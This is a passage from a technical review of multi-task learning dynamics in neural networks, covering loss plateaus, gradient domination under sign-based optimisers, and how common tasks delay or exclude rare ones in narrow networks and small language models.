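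Noise in the updates may also prolong a plateau. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the plateau from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, a factor of 3.6, and at 0.005 the network never left it. Training with the smallest batches, which give noisier gradients, took up to 1.8 times as many examples. Sahasrabudhe concludes that noise keeps the network near the guessing solution. If so, a second task could delay the first by making the updates noisier, even if the two share no direction. This effect would show up in the four-arm test as a similar delay from an unrelated task with equally noisy gradients.

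Most of these results come from one random seed per setting. Where Sahasrabudhe ran three seeds, the standard deviation of the wait was 22% to 71% of its mean. The effect of the learning rate also looks less regular in those runs. With K at 10, the mean wait rose from 5,950 steps at a rate of 0.003 to 9,867 at 0.005, then fell to 8,533 at 0.007. With K at 20, it rose from 5,750 steps at 0.002 to 30,300 at 0.003. The wait probably lengthens close to the rate at which training fails, but it probably doesn't increase steadily across all rates.

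Sahasrabudhe also tried a version with two selectors, one choosing among five groups of answers and the other among the four answers in a group. The loss fell from log 20 almost straight to zero, without stopping at log 5. The network could have learned one selector first, but it learned both after a single plateau.

### Features that improve while the loss is flat

A stalled task can also reshape the trunk in a consistent way. The best evidence comes from networks simpler than transformers. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, studied two-layer networks whose target depends on only a few directions in the input. Kumar tracked two things besides the loss:

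- Alignment, which is how closely the input directions that most affect the network's output match those of the target. It runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the worst-matched direction.
- Refit error, which is the error that remains after freezing the hidden layer and fitting the best output layer to it, with a limit on the size of the output weights.

For one family of targets, Kumar proves that with high probability the alignment rises by at least 0.5 and the refit error falls by more than 0.399 while the loss stays close to its starting value of 1. The loss falls later in the same run. In simulations with a target outside that family, the average alignment over 50 random starts rose from 0.028 to 0.986 in 200 updates. The refit error fell from 0.829 to 0.455, again with the loss near 1. The loss hardly changes because the neurons are still too small to affect the output when they turn towards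 the target's directions, like the dormant neurons that Kunin and colleagues describe.

Here A's updates keep changing the trunk without lowering A's loss, which meets another condition for a gating delay. The change would help B if B uses the directions A's neurons are turning toward, but hurt it if B needs those neurons to turn elsewhere. Kumar's networks each had only one target, so they can't show which effect would be larger. The theorem also assumes normally distributed inputs, exact gradients and starting weights that may have to be extremely small.

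The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, can strengthen the effect. In a companion paper, *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), Kumar studied Muon, an optimiser whose step length doesn't shrink with the gradient, so the weights keep moving even when the gradient is small. In all 33 configurations, the loss went up and down in a two-step cycle for thousands of steps while the features were either aligned with the target or still aligning. In deeper networks, Kumar could create a plateau by freezing the later layers while the first layer kept training, and end it by unfreezing them.

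With Muon as the optimiser, a small gradient is therefore weaker evidence that a task is having little effect on the trunk. In joint training, however, Muon rescales the sum of the tasks' gradients, so task A would still have little influence on a step if task B's gradient were much larger. In the deeper networks, momentum disrupted the effect, as did the approximation used in practical versions of Muon.

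### The closest tests of a held direction

No known study frees, removes or solves in advance the direction of a stalled task and then measures when the network learns a second task. The closest experiments start from something the network has already learned.

Singh and colleagues studied a transformer that could answer either from the examples in its input or by a rival strategy. When the data allowed only the first strategy, the network stayed on a long plateau. When the researchers fixed its upper layer to weights from a network that had ended up using the rival strategy, it learned quickly. The two strategies can share that layer, so in this case the weights learned with the rival strategy helped.

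The two strategies compete in the lower layer, where the heads make each token attend to the previous token under the first strategy and to itself under the rival. Singh and colleagues trained networks on the rival strategy alone and then switched them to data that allowed both. Networks that switched early used the examples in their input for a while, but those that switched late never did. A fully learned rival can therefore block the other strategy completely. This may be because it occupies the lower heads, or because little error remains to train anything else once the rival strategy produces correct answers. The second explanation would not apply to two separate tasks, because solving task A leaves task B's error in place.

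In two experiments, networks learned one task before training on another. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) reports that a network saved as it left one task's plateau had a shorter plateau on the next task. Sahasrabudhe first trained networks to produce the string from the answer, then trained them on the original task. They learned it at 0.75 times the usual speed when K was 5 and 1.31 times when K was 36. Each figure comes from one seed, and speed can vary that much between seeds.

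Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, come closer to measuring how much occupied neurons delay learning a new task. They trained networks on addition modulo 31, then switched them to subtraction or multiplication. After ordinary training on addition, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were nearly unused. With a modified rule that gave every neuron a gradient of the same size, the networks used almost all of them for addition. The table shows the average number of epochs (passes through the training data) before the network reached 90% accuracy on unseen examples of the new task.

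| Starting network | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,410 | 1,200 |
| Addition learned, with spare neurons | 640 | 1,800 |
| Addition learned, with nearly all neurons in use | 1,540 | 1,940 |

Subtraction uses the same basic features as addition but combines them differently. A network that had already learned addition learned subtraction in less than half the time, but only if it had spare neurons. When Sager and colleagues removed the nearly unused neurons before switching from addition to subtraction, the learning time rose from 652 epochs to 1,204. They estimate that the lack of free neurons explains about two thirds of the difference.

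Multiplication does not share addition's features, and an intervention showed that learning addition first delayed multiplication by at least 600 epochs, with or without spare neurons. But addition was already solved and no longer in the training data, so its gradient could not keep the network from reusing the neurons it had used for addition.

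## Two parity tasks learned one after the other

Gradient domination can make one task delay another even if the two share no direction. *Physics of Skill Learning* gives the clearest demonstration. Liu and colleagues trained small networks on unrelated tasks, then built three simple models to explain the order in which the networks learned them. Their evidence combines these experiments with simulation and derivation.

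### The Domino effect

The tasks are *sparse parities*, like the skills that Nam and colleagues studied. The network must tell whether the number of ones at a few fixed positions in a string of bits is odd or even, and it has to discover which positions matter. Knowing only some of them doesn't help, because the remaining bits leave odd and even equally likely. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) reports that networks need about n^O(k) steps to learn a parity of k bits in a string of n, so the number of steps rises steeply with each extra bit. Accuracy stays at chance for most of that time and then jumps, so each parity has its own plateau, even though the weights make steady progress during it.

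In the first experiment, a two-layer network learned two independent parities with frequencies (or weights) of 1 and 0.1. The optimiser was Adam, which divides each parameter's average recent gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so parameters with small gradients still move. The rare parity began to improve quickly only once the network had finished learning the common one, a pattern called the *Domino effect*. The rare parity took about twice as long as the common one, although its gradient, ten times smaller, would suggest ten times as long.

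Of the four training arms, this run is "B with A". The factor of two compares the rare parity with the common one, so it doesn't yet establish a gating delay. That requires a comparison with a run in which the network learns the rare parity alone.

### Orthogonal skills in a single update

The *Geometry model* removes almost everything except the optimiser. A list of 1,000 parameters represents the network, and each skill has its own direction in that list. A skill's level s is how far the parameters have moved along its direction. Each skill contributes a loss of (1 − s)², weighted by its frequency p. The directions are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't change the other skill's level.

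Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the summed gradient of a random batch of examples, each skill grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − s), where p is its frequency and s is its current level. With frequencies of 0.95 and 0.05, the rare skill takes about 19 times as long to learn as the common one. The common skill doesn't slow it down, just as the weak mode in the linear network of Saxe and colleagues is learned late but isn't held back by the stronger one.

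Unlike SGD, SignGD moves every parameter by the same fixed amount and uses only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction. Suppose there are two parameters, the common skill's direction is (1, 1) and the rare skill's is (1, −1). With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the common skill pulls the parameters by (0.9, 0.9) and the rare skill by (0.1, −0.1), which sum to (1.0, 0.8). SGD follows that sum, so both skills advance. SignGD turns it into (1, 1), which lies entirely along the common skill's direction, so the rare skill makes no progress until the common skill's pull has shrunk to 0.1. By then, the network has learned 89% of the common skill. After that, about nine steps in ten go to the rare skill.

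With 1,000 parameters and random directions, the network still makes some progress on the rare skill. If the entries of each direction follow a normal distribution and one gradient is nine times as large as the other, the larger gradient has the same sign as their sum in about 96% of the parameters. The smaller gradient has the same sign as the sum in about 54%, barely better than chance, and the rare skill advances at about 11% of the speed it would have alone. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the number of matching signs for the common skill started high and fell as the network learned that skill, while the number for the rare skill rose.

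They compared three optimisers on two skills with increasingly unequal frequencies:

- With SGD, the rare skill's learning time grew roughly as one over its frequency.
- With SignGD, it levelled off at about twice the common skill's time, however rare the skill was.
- With Adam, it grew with the imbalance, but more slowly than with SGD.

The rare skill therefore has a shorter wait under SignGD than under SGD, but a larger gating delay. Removing the common skill would roughly halve the rare skill's learning time under SignGD and leave it unchanged under SGD.

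The Geometry model matches the parity experiment imperfectly, because the experiment used Adam and only SignGD produces a robust Domino effect in the model. SignGD is Adam without its two running averages. By default, Adam estimates gradient size by averaging over roughly the last 1,000 steps. This estimate probably stays large for a while after the common skill's gradient has shrunk, which would keep the rare skill's steps small.

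The absence of a delay under SGD also depends on using the same learning rate in both runs. If each run gets its own best learning rate, a common task can delay a rare one by limiting the rate at which they train together. With each trained alone, a skill with frequency 0.05 would tolerate a learning rate 19 times higher than one with frequency 0.95. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, point out that steps large enough for rare classes would make training unstable on the common ones. Wu and colleagues describe the same constraint in multi-task reinforcement learning, where the arithmetic problems with the largest gradients limit the learning rate for every task.

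### How long the rare skill waits

The *Resource model* replaces the 1,000 parameters with one equation per skill. Let u be the part of a skill that the network has not yet learned, starting at 1. Then

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ p_j u_j + N_0),

where η is an effective learning rate and the sum runs over all the skills. The product p_i u_i stands for the size of skill i's gradient. Each skill thus receives a share of a fixed total, in proportion to its gradient. N_0 is the wasted share, which goes to no skill. It is the only quantity that Liu and colleagues had to fit, and with a suitable value the equation closely follows the Geometry model.

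The following figures are calculated from this equation, not taken from the paper. With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, no waste and η = 1, the two rates of progress add up to 1, so the total progress on both skills equals the time elapsed. When the rare skill has 10% of its error left, it has progressed by 0.9. The common skill's error shrinks nine times as fast on a logarithmic scale, so by then only a billionth of it remains and its progress is almost exactly 1. The rare skill therefore reaches this point at time 1.9, compared with 0.9 without the common skill.

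The gating delay is 1.0, the time the network would need to learn the common skill alone. Rarity hardly affects the delay. If both skills were equally frequent, the rare skill would reach the same point at 1.8.

In this calculation the common skill improves from the start, and the rare skill is delayed while the network learns the common one. If the common skill is instead stuck on a plateau, where it never improves but keeps its full gradient, the rare skill's rate is 0.1u/(0.9 + 0.1u). The rare skill then takes 0.9 + 9 ln 10, or about 21.6, to reach 10% error.

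That figure is an upper estimate, because a task's gradient is small on a flat stretch of the loss surface. If the stuck task keeps only a fraction f of its full gradient, the time drops to about 0.9 + 20.7f.

| Common skill | Time for the rare skill to reach 10% error |
|---|---|
| Absent | 0.9 |
| Learning normally | 1.9 |
| Stuck, with its full gradient | 21.6 |
| Stuck, with 10% of its gradient | 3.0 |
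| Stuck, with 1% of its gradient | 1.1 |

A stuck skill must keep more than about 5% of its full gradient to delay the rare skill more than a normally learning skill would.

However, whether the stuck task dominates depends on the size of its gradient relative to the rare task's. Liu and colleagues note that parity gradients are small at the start of training and grow once the network gets close to a solution. If both tasks are on their plateaus, both gradients are small, but the common task's can still be ten times as large as the rare task's. So a plateau in the common task prevents its gradient from dominating only if the rare task isn't on a similar plateau.

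Waste doesn't change the size of the delay in this model. With N_0 = 0.1, the rare skill takes 3.2 alone and 4.2 with the common skill, so the delay is still 1.0. When N_0 is very large, the denominator is almost constant, so each skill progresses at a rate set by its own gradient, as under SGD. In the simulations, noisier gradients and smaller batches raised N_0, as did higher learning rates over most of the range. A delay of fixed length is harder to notice in noisy training because it is a smaller part of the total time.

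The *Domino model* is the extreme case, with no waste and with each skill far rarer than the one before. The network learns the skills one at a time, and each takes the same time t_0. If frequencies fall as one over the square of a skill's rank, the network finishes the tenth skill at 10t_0. If each skill took a time inversely proportional to its frequency, the tenth would take 100 times as long as the most common one. In the Geometry model, this strict sequence appeared only for the first few skills, and only when frequencies fell steeply. The other learning curves overlapped.

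### When the optimiser removes the delay

Domination still occurs only when tasks share parameters. Liu and colleagues showed this with four quantities whose squares were weighted 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in the loss. When each quantity was a single trainable parameter, SignGD reduced all four at the same pace. When they rotated the problem so that every parameter affected every quantity, SignGD reduced them one after another. SGD produced the same curves in both versions.

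The same dependence appears in models of memory. Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, studied a simplified transformer that learns facts such as the capital of France, for which it must use both the subject (France) and the relation (capital). When there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often than each relation. Under an idealised SignGD, the order of learning depended on how the researchers encoded the words as vectors. One encoding gave no gap between learning subjects and learning relations, another gave a long gap, and a third reversed the order, although the vectors were at right angles in every case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, prove that Adam can learn rare items much less well than common ones under some encodings.

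A language model's output layer is closer to the unrotated case, because each word has its own row of weights. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model and grouped words by frequency. Plain SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups. Adam made progress on all groups at once, so rare words did not have to wait for common ones. This is evidence against a strong Domino effect at the level of single words, though skills that depend on the shared layers could still behave differently.

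Sign-based updates also don't always help rare items. Kunstner and Bach (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* that, in a simple next-word model, sign descent needs far fewer steps than gradient descent when word frequencies fall as they do in ordinary text. When frequencies fall more steeply, sign descent scales worse with vocabulary size.

Muon treats a layer's gradient as a matrix, splits it into *singular directions* (matched pairs of input and output patterns), and takes a step of the same size in each. In Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, the network's directions first line up with the target and then all grow at the same rate. Weak directions finish first because they have less to grow, whereas under gradient descent the strong ones finish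 first. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in their facts model. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, gradient descent took about twice as long to learn the subjects as the relations, while Muon took about the same time for both. Rotating the encodings made no difference to either optimiser.

If two tasks' gradients occupy separate singular directions, Muon should therefore keep the larger gradient from dominating the smaller one, but the larger can still dominate where they overlap.

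These results assume exact gradients. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that with small batches, networks trained with Muon learn in sequence again. When the gradient is small compared with its noise, the sign of the noisy gradient is nearly random, but the sign's average is roughly proportional to the true gradient, so the update again favours strong features.

Their formula also implies that an unsolved task can delay others by adding noise. The noise increases with the total loss, and when it is high, the speed at which a feature is learned is inversely proportional to the square root of that loss. If an unsolved task accounted for three quarters of the total loss, removing it would double the speed at which the network learned everything else. This inference assumes that the noise from one task reaches the parameters of the others.

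### A parity that can reuse two others

The Domino effect also occurred among tasks of equal frequency. Liu and colleagues gave a network with 50 hidden neurons strings of 32 bits and three tasks:

- the parity of bits 1 and 2
- the parity of bits 3 and 4
- the parity of bits 1 to 4.

The four-bit parity is the parity of the two-bit answers, so a network that computes both two-bit parities needs to combine only two values. The network began to learn the four-bit parity just after it reached perfect accuracy on both two-bit parities.

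Domination could produce the same curves, because a four-bit parity has a smaller gradient at the start than a two-bit parity. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues replaced bits 1 to 4 in the last task with bits 5 to 8. The new task is equally hard by itself and is trained alongside the same two-bit parities, but their answers don't help with it. The network learned it much later than the original task. Domination alone would have delayed both versions equally, so the two-bit parities must have sped up the original four-bit parity, which could reuse their answers.

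Unlike the four training arms, which keep B and change A, the control changes B and keeps A. It clearly shows that A helps, but it doesn't show that the four-bit parity is hard to learn without the two-bit ones, so it doesn't establish that they are prerequisites. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested for this kind of dependence on a harder problem. Their composite task was a 16-bit parity made up of four separate four-bit parities. They trained 40 networks on the composite task together with its four components, and 40 on the composite task alone. Both groups saw 2,000 composite examples per step, so any difference between them isn't due to the number of composite examples.

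With the components, 27 of the 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. Without them, none did. A is a prerequisite for B in practice, because removing A delays B beyond the end of training.

How the components help is less certain. The network may compute the four small parities in its first hidden layer and combine them in the second. But networks with only one hidden layer have no second layer for combining them, and 19 of 40 still learned the composite task when they trained on the components, although more slowly. So part of the benefit probably comes from something simpler, such as learning which of the 64 bits matter.

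A network doesn't always reuse one task's answer to learn another, even when it can. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) built a hierarchy in which each child task combines its parent's answer with a parity of its own. When the children were 1.1 times as frequent as the parents, the networks learned the parents first. When the children were 5 times as frequent, the networks learned most of them before the parents, apparently without using the parents' answers. The tasks were the same in both cases, so whether A is a prerequisite of B can depend on the mixture of training data as well as on the logic of the tasks.

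Minniti and colleagues also trained a network on 32 tasks, each of which combined a private parity with a parity shared by all the tasks. The answer to each task was the NAND of its two parities, which is 0 only if both are 1. One task's loss first fell to about half a bit, the loss expected from learning the private parity alone, and stopped there. If the private parity is 0, the answer is 1, but if the private parity is 1, the answer depends on the shared parity, which the network hadn't learned yet. The loss fell again when the network learned the shared parity. Tasks that depend on the same unlearned component can thus leave their plateaus together without slowing one another down.

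The Resource model can reproduce dependence only with adjustments by hand, so it describes the learning curves well enough but doesn't predict them. Liu and colleagues multiplied the four-bit parity's rate by (1 − u_1)^γ (1 − u_2)^γ, which is meant to stay small until the network has learned both two-bit parities. They set γ to 0.01, but with that value the product is already above 0.95 when the network has learned a tenth of each, so it barely holds back the four-bit parity. To fit the version with bits 5 to 8, they had to raise that task's gradient weight from 0.0045 to 0.08 after 2,000 steps.

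### Why this is not a held direction

Liu and colleagues come closest to removing the influence of one task on another in an experiment where a network received two numbers, x and y, and had to output x² and y². They made y² the rare task by setting y to zero in 99% of the examples. In nearly all of 100 random seeds, the network took at least twice as long to learn y² as x². They then split the network into two unconnected halves, one for each number. In most seeds, the halves learned their tasks in about the same time.

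This intervention shows that sharing the network caused most of the extra wait, but not which effect of sharing was responsible. Splitting the network prevents the gradient of x² from dominating, but it also ends any competition for hidden units and any conflict over a direction. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to domination, which fits their models. In the Domino model, dividing the parameters equally among n skills cuts the total learning time from nt_0 to √n t_0, because each skill is learned more slowly but all are learned at the same time.

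Neither the experiments nor the models require the common task to occupy a direction that the rare task needs. In the Geometry model, the directions are orthogonal by construction, yet the delay still appears. In the Resource model, the common skill affects the rare one only through its own frequency and remaining error. Any unrelated task with the same gradient would cause the same delay, which is the pattern attributed to domination in the comparison of the four training arms.

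Liu and colleagues do have a version for cases with more skills than parameters, in which the skills' directions overlap. Each skill's rate then includes the gradients of the others, multiplied by the overlap between their directions. With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and an overlap of −0.5, the rare skill in the equation gets worse at first, at a rate of 0.35, while the common skill improves at 0.85, which is much closer to a held direction. In their simulations of this version, some skills got worse before they improved, and some ended up worse than guessing. But these runs don't isolate the effect of a single stuck task, because they contained many skills with random overlaps and the common skills were improving.

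Changing the optimiser would help distinguish the two mechanisms. In the w and v model, the gradients cancel and the delay occurs under plain gradient descent. In the Geometry model, switching from SignGD to plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate removes the delay. If including A delays B's onset under both optimisers, domination through rescaled updates can't be the whole explanation.

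## Common tasks that keep rare tasks from being learned in narrow models

In the Resource model, a rare skill is always learned eventually, because the common skill's gradient shrinks as the network learns it. The rare skill may never be learned if the trunk is too narrow to hold both. Huang and colleagues work out when common tasks keep a rare one from being learned in a linear network, then look for the same pattern in language models with up to 4 billion parameters. In their account, the common tasks are not fully learned because the trunk is too narrow, not because they are stuck on a plateau, so this is a case of feature competition.

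### Which features a narrow trunk keeps

The network trains on a mixture of regression tasks. Its trunk is an encoder that reduces the input to N numbers, where N is the trunk's width, and each task has its own linear head. A formula gives the best heads for any given encoder, so only the encoder needs analysis. Task k supplies a fraction π_k of the examples, and its target depends on several directions in the input, called its features. Each feature has a strength λ, the amount by which the task's loss falls once the trunk encodes that feature. All features are at right angles to each other, so no two tasks share any.

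With the best heads, a task's loss is the total strength of whatever lies outside the encoder's N directions. The total loss weights each task by its frequency, so encoding a feature lowers it by

u = π_k λ,

which Huang and colleagues call the feature's utility. The best encoder of width N keeps the N features with the highest utilities. For example, the main feature of a task that supplies 1% of the data might have a strength of 1 and so a utility of 0.01. A minor feature with a strength of 0.05, in a task that supplies 40% of the data, has a utility of 0.02 and takes precedence.

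Huang and colleagues trained such networks on 32 tasks. When each task had only one feature, the theory predicted that a network would need a width of exactly k to learn the kth most common task, and the results matched as closely as the tested widths allowed. When the rarer tasks also had more features, utility still predicted which features the network would learn, but frequency alone no longer did.

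### How a common feature displaces a rare one

The common tasks' gradient on the encoder U is

G = 2(I − P)MU,

where P projects onto the encoder's directions and M contains the common tasks' features, weighted by utility. Splitting M into two square roots gives one factor whose squared size is the residual δ, and another whose size is at most the square root of the highest utility. Their product gives the bound quoted at the start, 2√(λδ), with λ now standing for that highest utility. A small residual therefore means a small gradient, but a large residual needn't mean a large one. Suppose the common features have utilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. An encoder of width 1 that has learned the strongest leaves a residual of 0.35, and the bound allows a gradient of up to 0.75. But the actual gradient is zero, because the encoder is already in the best position for the common tasks. They push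 on it only when something turns it away.

A rare task does that. Suppose one of the encoder's directions turns by an angle θ from a common feature with utility μ towards a rare feature with utility u_r. The total loss then changes by

(μ − u_r) sin²θ.

If μ is larger, the loss rises and training turns the direction back. If u_r is larger, training continues the turn until the rare feature replaces the common one. The weakest common feature in the trunk is the easiest to replace, so the network keeps the rare feature only if its utility exceeds that of the Nth strongest common feature. The table applies this to a rare feature with a utility of 0.08.

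| Width | Weakest common feature in a trunk without the rare one | Outcome for the rare feature | Final common residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Displaced | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Displaced | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Displaced | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | Kept, replacing the 0.05 feature | 0.05 |
| 5 | None, one direction is spare | Kept alongside all four | 0 |

The common tasks end with the same residual at widths 3 and 4, but the network keeps the rare feature only at width 4. So the network can learn a rare task before it has fully learned the common ones, if using the contested direction for the rare feature helps more than using it to improve the common tasks further.

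The same equations give the learning time. As one direction turns from the common feature to the rare one, the tangent of θ grows as e^(2(u_r − μ)t). The paper doesn't report the times below, which are calculated from these equations. The calculation assumes that the tangent starts at 0.001 and that the rare feature counts as learned once the encoder captures 90% of it.

| Rare utility | Width 5 | Width 4, all tasks from the start | Width 4, common tasks learned first |
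|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 50 | 50 | 133 |
| 0.06 | 67 | 70 | 400 |
| 0.051 | 78 | 550 | 4,000 |
| 0.04 | 100 | Never | Never |

At width 5 the rare task takes as long as it would alone, so the extra time at width 4 is a gating delay. When all tasks train together, the delay is small unless the rare feature and the feature it competes with have nearly equal utilities, because the rare feature becomes the stronger one while both are still weak. When the network has learned the common tasks first, the rare feature has to displace one that is already strong, which takes much longer. The figures in the last column are minimums, since training first on only the common tasks would also shrink the encoder's overlap with the rare feature.

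Solving A in advance therefore delays learning B here, whereas the held-direction account predicts that B will be learned earlier. If the trunk is narrow enough for the two predictions to differ, the training arm with A already solved can help distinguish the accounts, which it could not do in the w and v model.

### Overwriting between rare batches

The calculation so far uses average gradients, but batches from a rare task arrive only occasionally, and all the updates in between come from common tasks. Huang and colleagues calculate the effect of these gaps for a trunk with a single neuron that mostly encodes the common task. Each update on the common task shrinks the neuron's tilt towards the rare task by a factor of 1 − 2η, where η is the step size, so after G such updates about e^(−2ηG) of the tilt remains. With a step size of 0.001, 88% remains after 64 updates but only 8% after 1,280,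 so after the longer gap the next rare batch has to rebuild the tilt almost from nothing. In a wider trunk, a spare neuron can keep its tilt because it isn't needed to encode common features.

To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for gaps of G steps, then put all the missed examples into one batch, so the task's overall frequency was the same for every gap. At the longest gap, 1,280 steps, the rare examples made up about three quarters of that batch. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each such batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough for later batches to add to what they had learned. By the end of training, longer gaps had weakened the rare task's signal at every width, but far more steeply in narrow networks.

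However, equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal changes to the weights. The experiment used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and capped the length of each gradient, so a batch with 1,280 steps' worth of rare examples moved the weights much less than 1,280 times as far. Long gaps would therefore have weakened learning of the rare task even without overwriting, which may be partly why they hurt at every width. The measured decay between injections and its dependence on width are better evidence of overwriting.

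### Rare tasks injected into language-model pretraining

For a more realistic test, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models from scratch at five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. They used text from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and injected artificial tasks that ordinary text was unlikely to contain. Each of 100 random tokens stood for a number from 0 to 99, but the model was never given the numbers themselves. In the comparison task, the model received two of these tokens and had to predict a third indicating whether the first number was smaller. In the addition task, it had to predict the token for their sum modulo 100. The researchers used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing.

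Task examples ranged in frequency from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned rarer versions of both tasks and did well on pairs they had not trained on. Grokking appeared on the addition task only in larger models that trained on it often. Huang and colleagues also repeated the gap experiment, injecting N comparison examples every N batches. The loss was almost identical across short gaps but rose with longer ones.

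They then looked for the features that the models used. For the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer's output encoded the order of the 100 tokens. Replacing a token's value along this direction with another token's changed the answer as predicted in 96% of cases, so the model relied on it. For addition, the features were Fourier modes, which are waves of different frequencies over the numbers 0 to 99. Larger models and models that saw the tasks more often had more of these features. The evidence that common tasks displaced the comparison feature in a small model comes from the gradients, because the replacement test shows only what a successful model uses.

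Huang and colleagues compared batch gradients with a reference gradient from all 10,000 pairs, using the first-layer neurons most involved in the task. The training runs included 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. For batches containing task examples, the average cosine with the reference was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, the cosine varied widely between batches. The gradient from ordinary text alone had a cosine with the reference of 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. They conclude that ordinary text interferes with the task in the small model but hardly at all in the large one.

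### How much the gradient cosines explain

An average cosine of 0.10 is an odd sign of interference, because a positive cosine means that ordinary text helps the task. Huang and colleagues attribute the figure to random collisions between the two gradients. If so, the damage must come from variation around the average, when the cosine is sometimes negative and ordinary text hinders the task.

Size alone would produce some of the difference in those swings. The cosine between two unrelated vectors with n entries is typically about 1/√n. Each first-layer neuron receives 192 inputs in the 20-million-parameter model and 2,048 in the 1-billion-parameter model. If the comparison used the same number of neurons in both, chance would make the swings about 3.3 times as wide in the smaller model. The reported spreads, 0.09 and 0.02, differ by a factor of 4.5. Fewer collisions could still help a large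 model retain a rare task, but this explanation doesn't require the model to have finished learning any common task.

Cosine similarity also cannot test the bound on the common tasks' gradient, because it ignores the gradient's length. A language model never finishes learning to predict ordinary text, so the OLMo results fit better with gradients that point in unrelated directions than with gradients that have shrunk to near zero.

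The link between residual and gradient is also loose across tasks, so a nearly solved task can have a larger gradient than one with much left to learn. In the reinforcement learning runs of Wu and colleagues, each task's gradient shrank as the model improved at it, as the bound would suggest. Yet the maths task with the dominant gradient was arithmetic, on which a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 99% accuracy. In another mixture, writing code had squared gradient lengths up to 15 times those of a maths task, but some of the smallest gains.

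The injected examples and the ordinary text also have no inputs in common, so the cosine between their gradients may mostly reflect how the inputs differ, as in the molecular experiment of *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*.

Even a sound measure of conflict may not predict how well a model does on unseen examples. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) trained networks on groups of 2 to 20 image tasks and varied which tasks accompanied a chosen one. They measured conflict by the cosine between the chosen task's gradient and the sum of the group's gradients. Lower cosines went with noisier gradients and a loss surface that rose more sharply around the current weights, but the cosine had almost no correlation with test accuracy. When the chosen task was classifying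 fish, the group with the lowest cosine gave the best accuracy.

Their cosine measure has its own flaw, because it falls as the number of tasks grows even if none of them conflict. For gradients of equal length at right angles, the cosine is 0.71 with two tasks and 0.22 with twenty. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by separating the task's own gradient from the rest. The two studies also measure different outcomes. A gating delay concerns how quickly a task is learned, and conflict was associated with worse optimisation in the image experiments. Those results are therefore compatible with a delay, but they are evidence against using the cosine to explain how well a model performs on unseen examples.

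Mueller and colleagues also found that networks with the same training loss could differ in test accuracy from early in training, depending on which other tasks they were trained on. A clothing classifier trained alongside a task with more clothing images did better on unseen images than one trained alone. When the extra images had random labels, it did worse. Two runs with the same training loss could therefore start improving on unseen examples at different times.

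*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) analysed a mechanism in classification that has a similar name but works in the opposite way. A network that has learned one useful feature makes so few errors that little signal remains to teach it other features of the same task. In the account of Huang and colleagues, common tasks block a rare one because they could still use the space.

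### From a delay to permanent exclusion

To check whether narrow networks just needed more time, Huang and colleagues extended six of their linear runs from 100,000 to 1 million steps. The networks learned the tasks that fitted within their width early, while the loss on the other tasks stayed near that of a constant guess throughout. This is strong evidence of exclusion, because the theory predicts it and the other tasks showed no sign of slow improvement.

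The language models show both patterns. Huang and colleagues compared the loss on the comparison task with the loss on general text. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, the curves for all model sizes roughly coincided, so a small model learned the task later only because it learned everything later. At one example per batch, the smaller models' curves diverged from the shared curve one by one and levelled off at different losses. These runs lasted only about 50,000 steps, so the flat curves could be long plateaus.

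Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether the models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. With 320,000 biographies making up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model still had almost zero accuracy after 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times.

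As the biographies' share of the training data fell, the delay in learning them grew until they seemed to be excluded altogether. Between shares of 80% and 40%, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy rose in proportion to one over the share, as expected if the model needed a fixed number of biography examples and the web text only spaced them out. Below 40%, the number of steps rose much faster. At 25%, it was more than 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted, and more than twice what an exponential predicted. The model now needed more biography examples as well as more steps, so the web text did more than dilute them. Learning time in the linear model follows a similar curve, growing without limit as the rare feature's utility falls towards that of its weakest rival.

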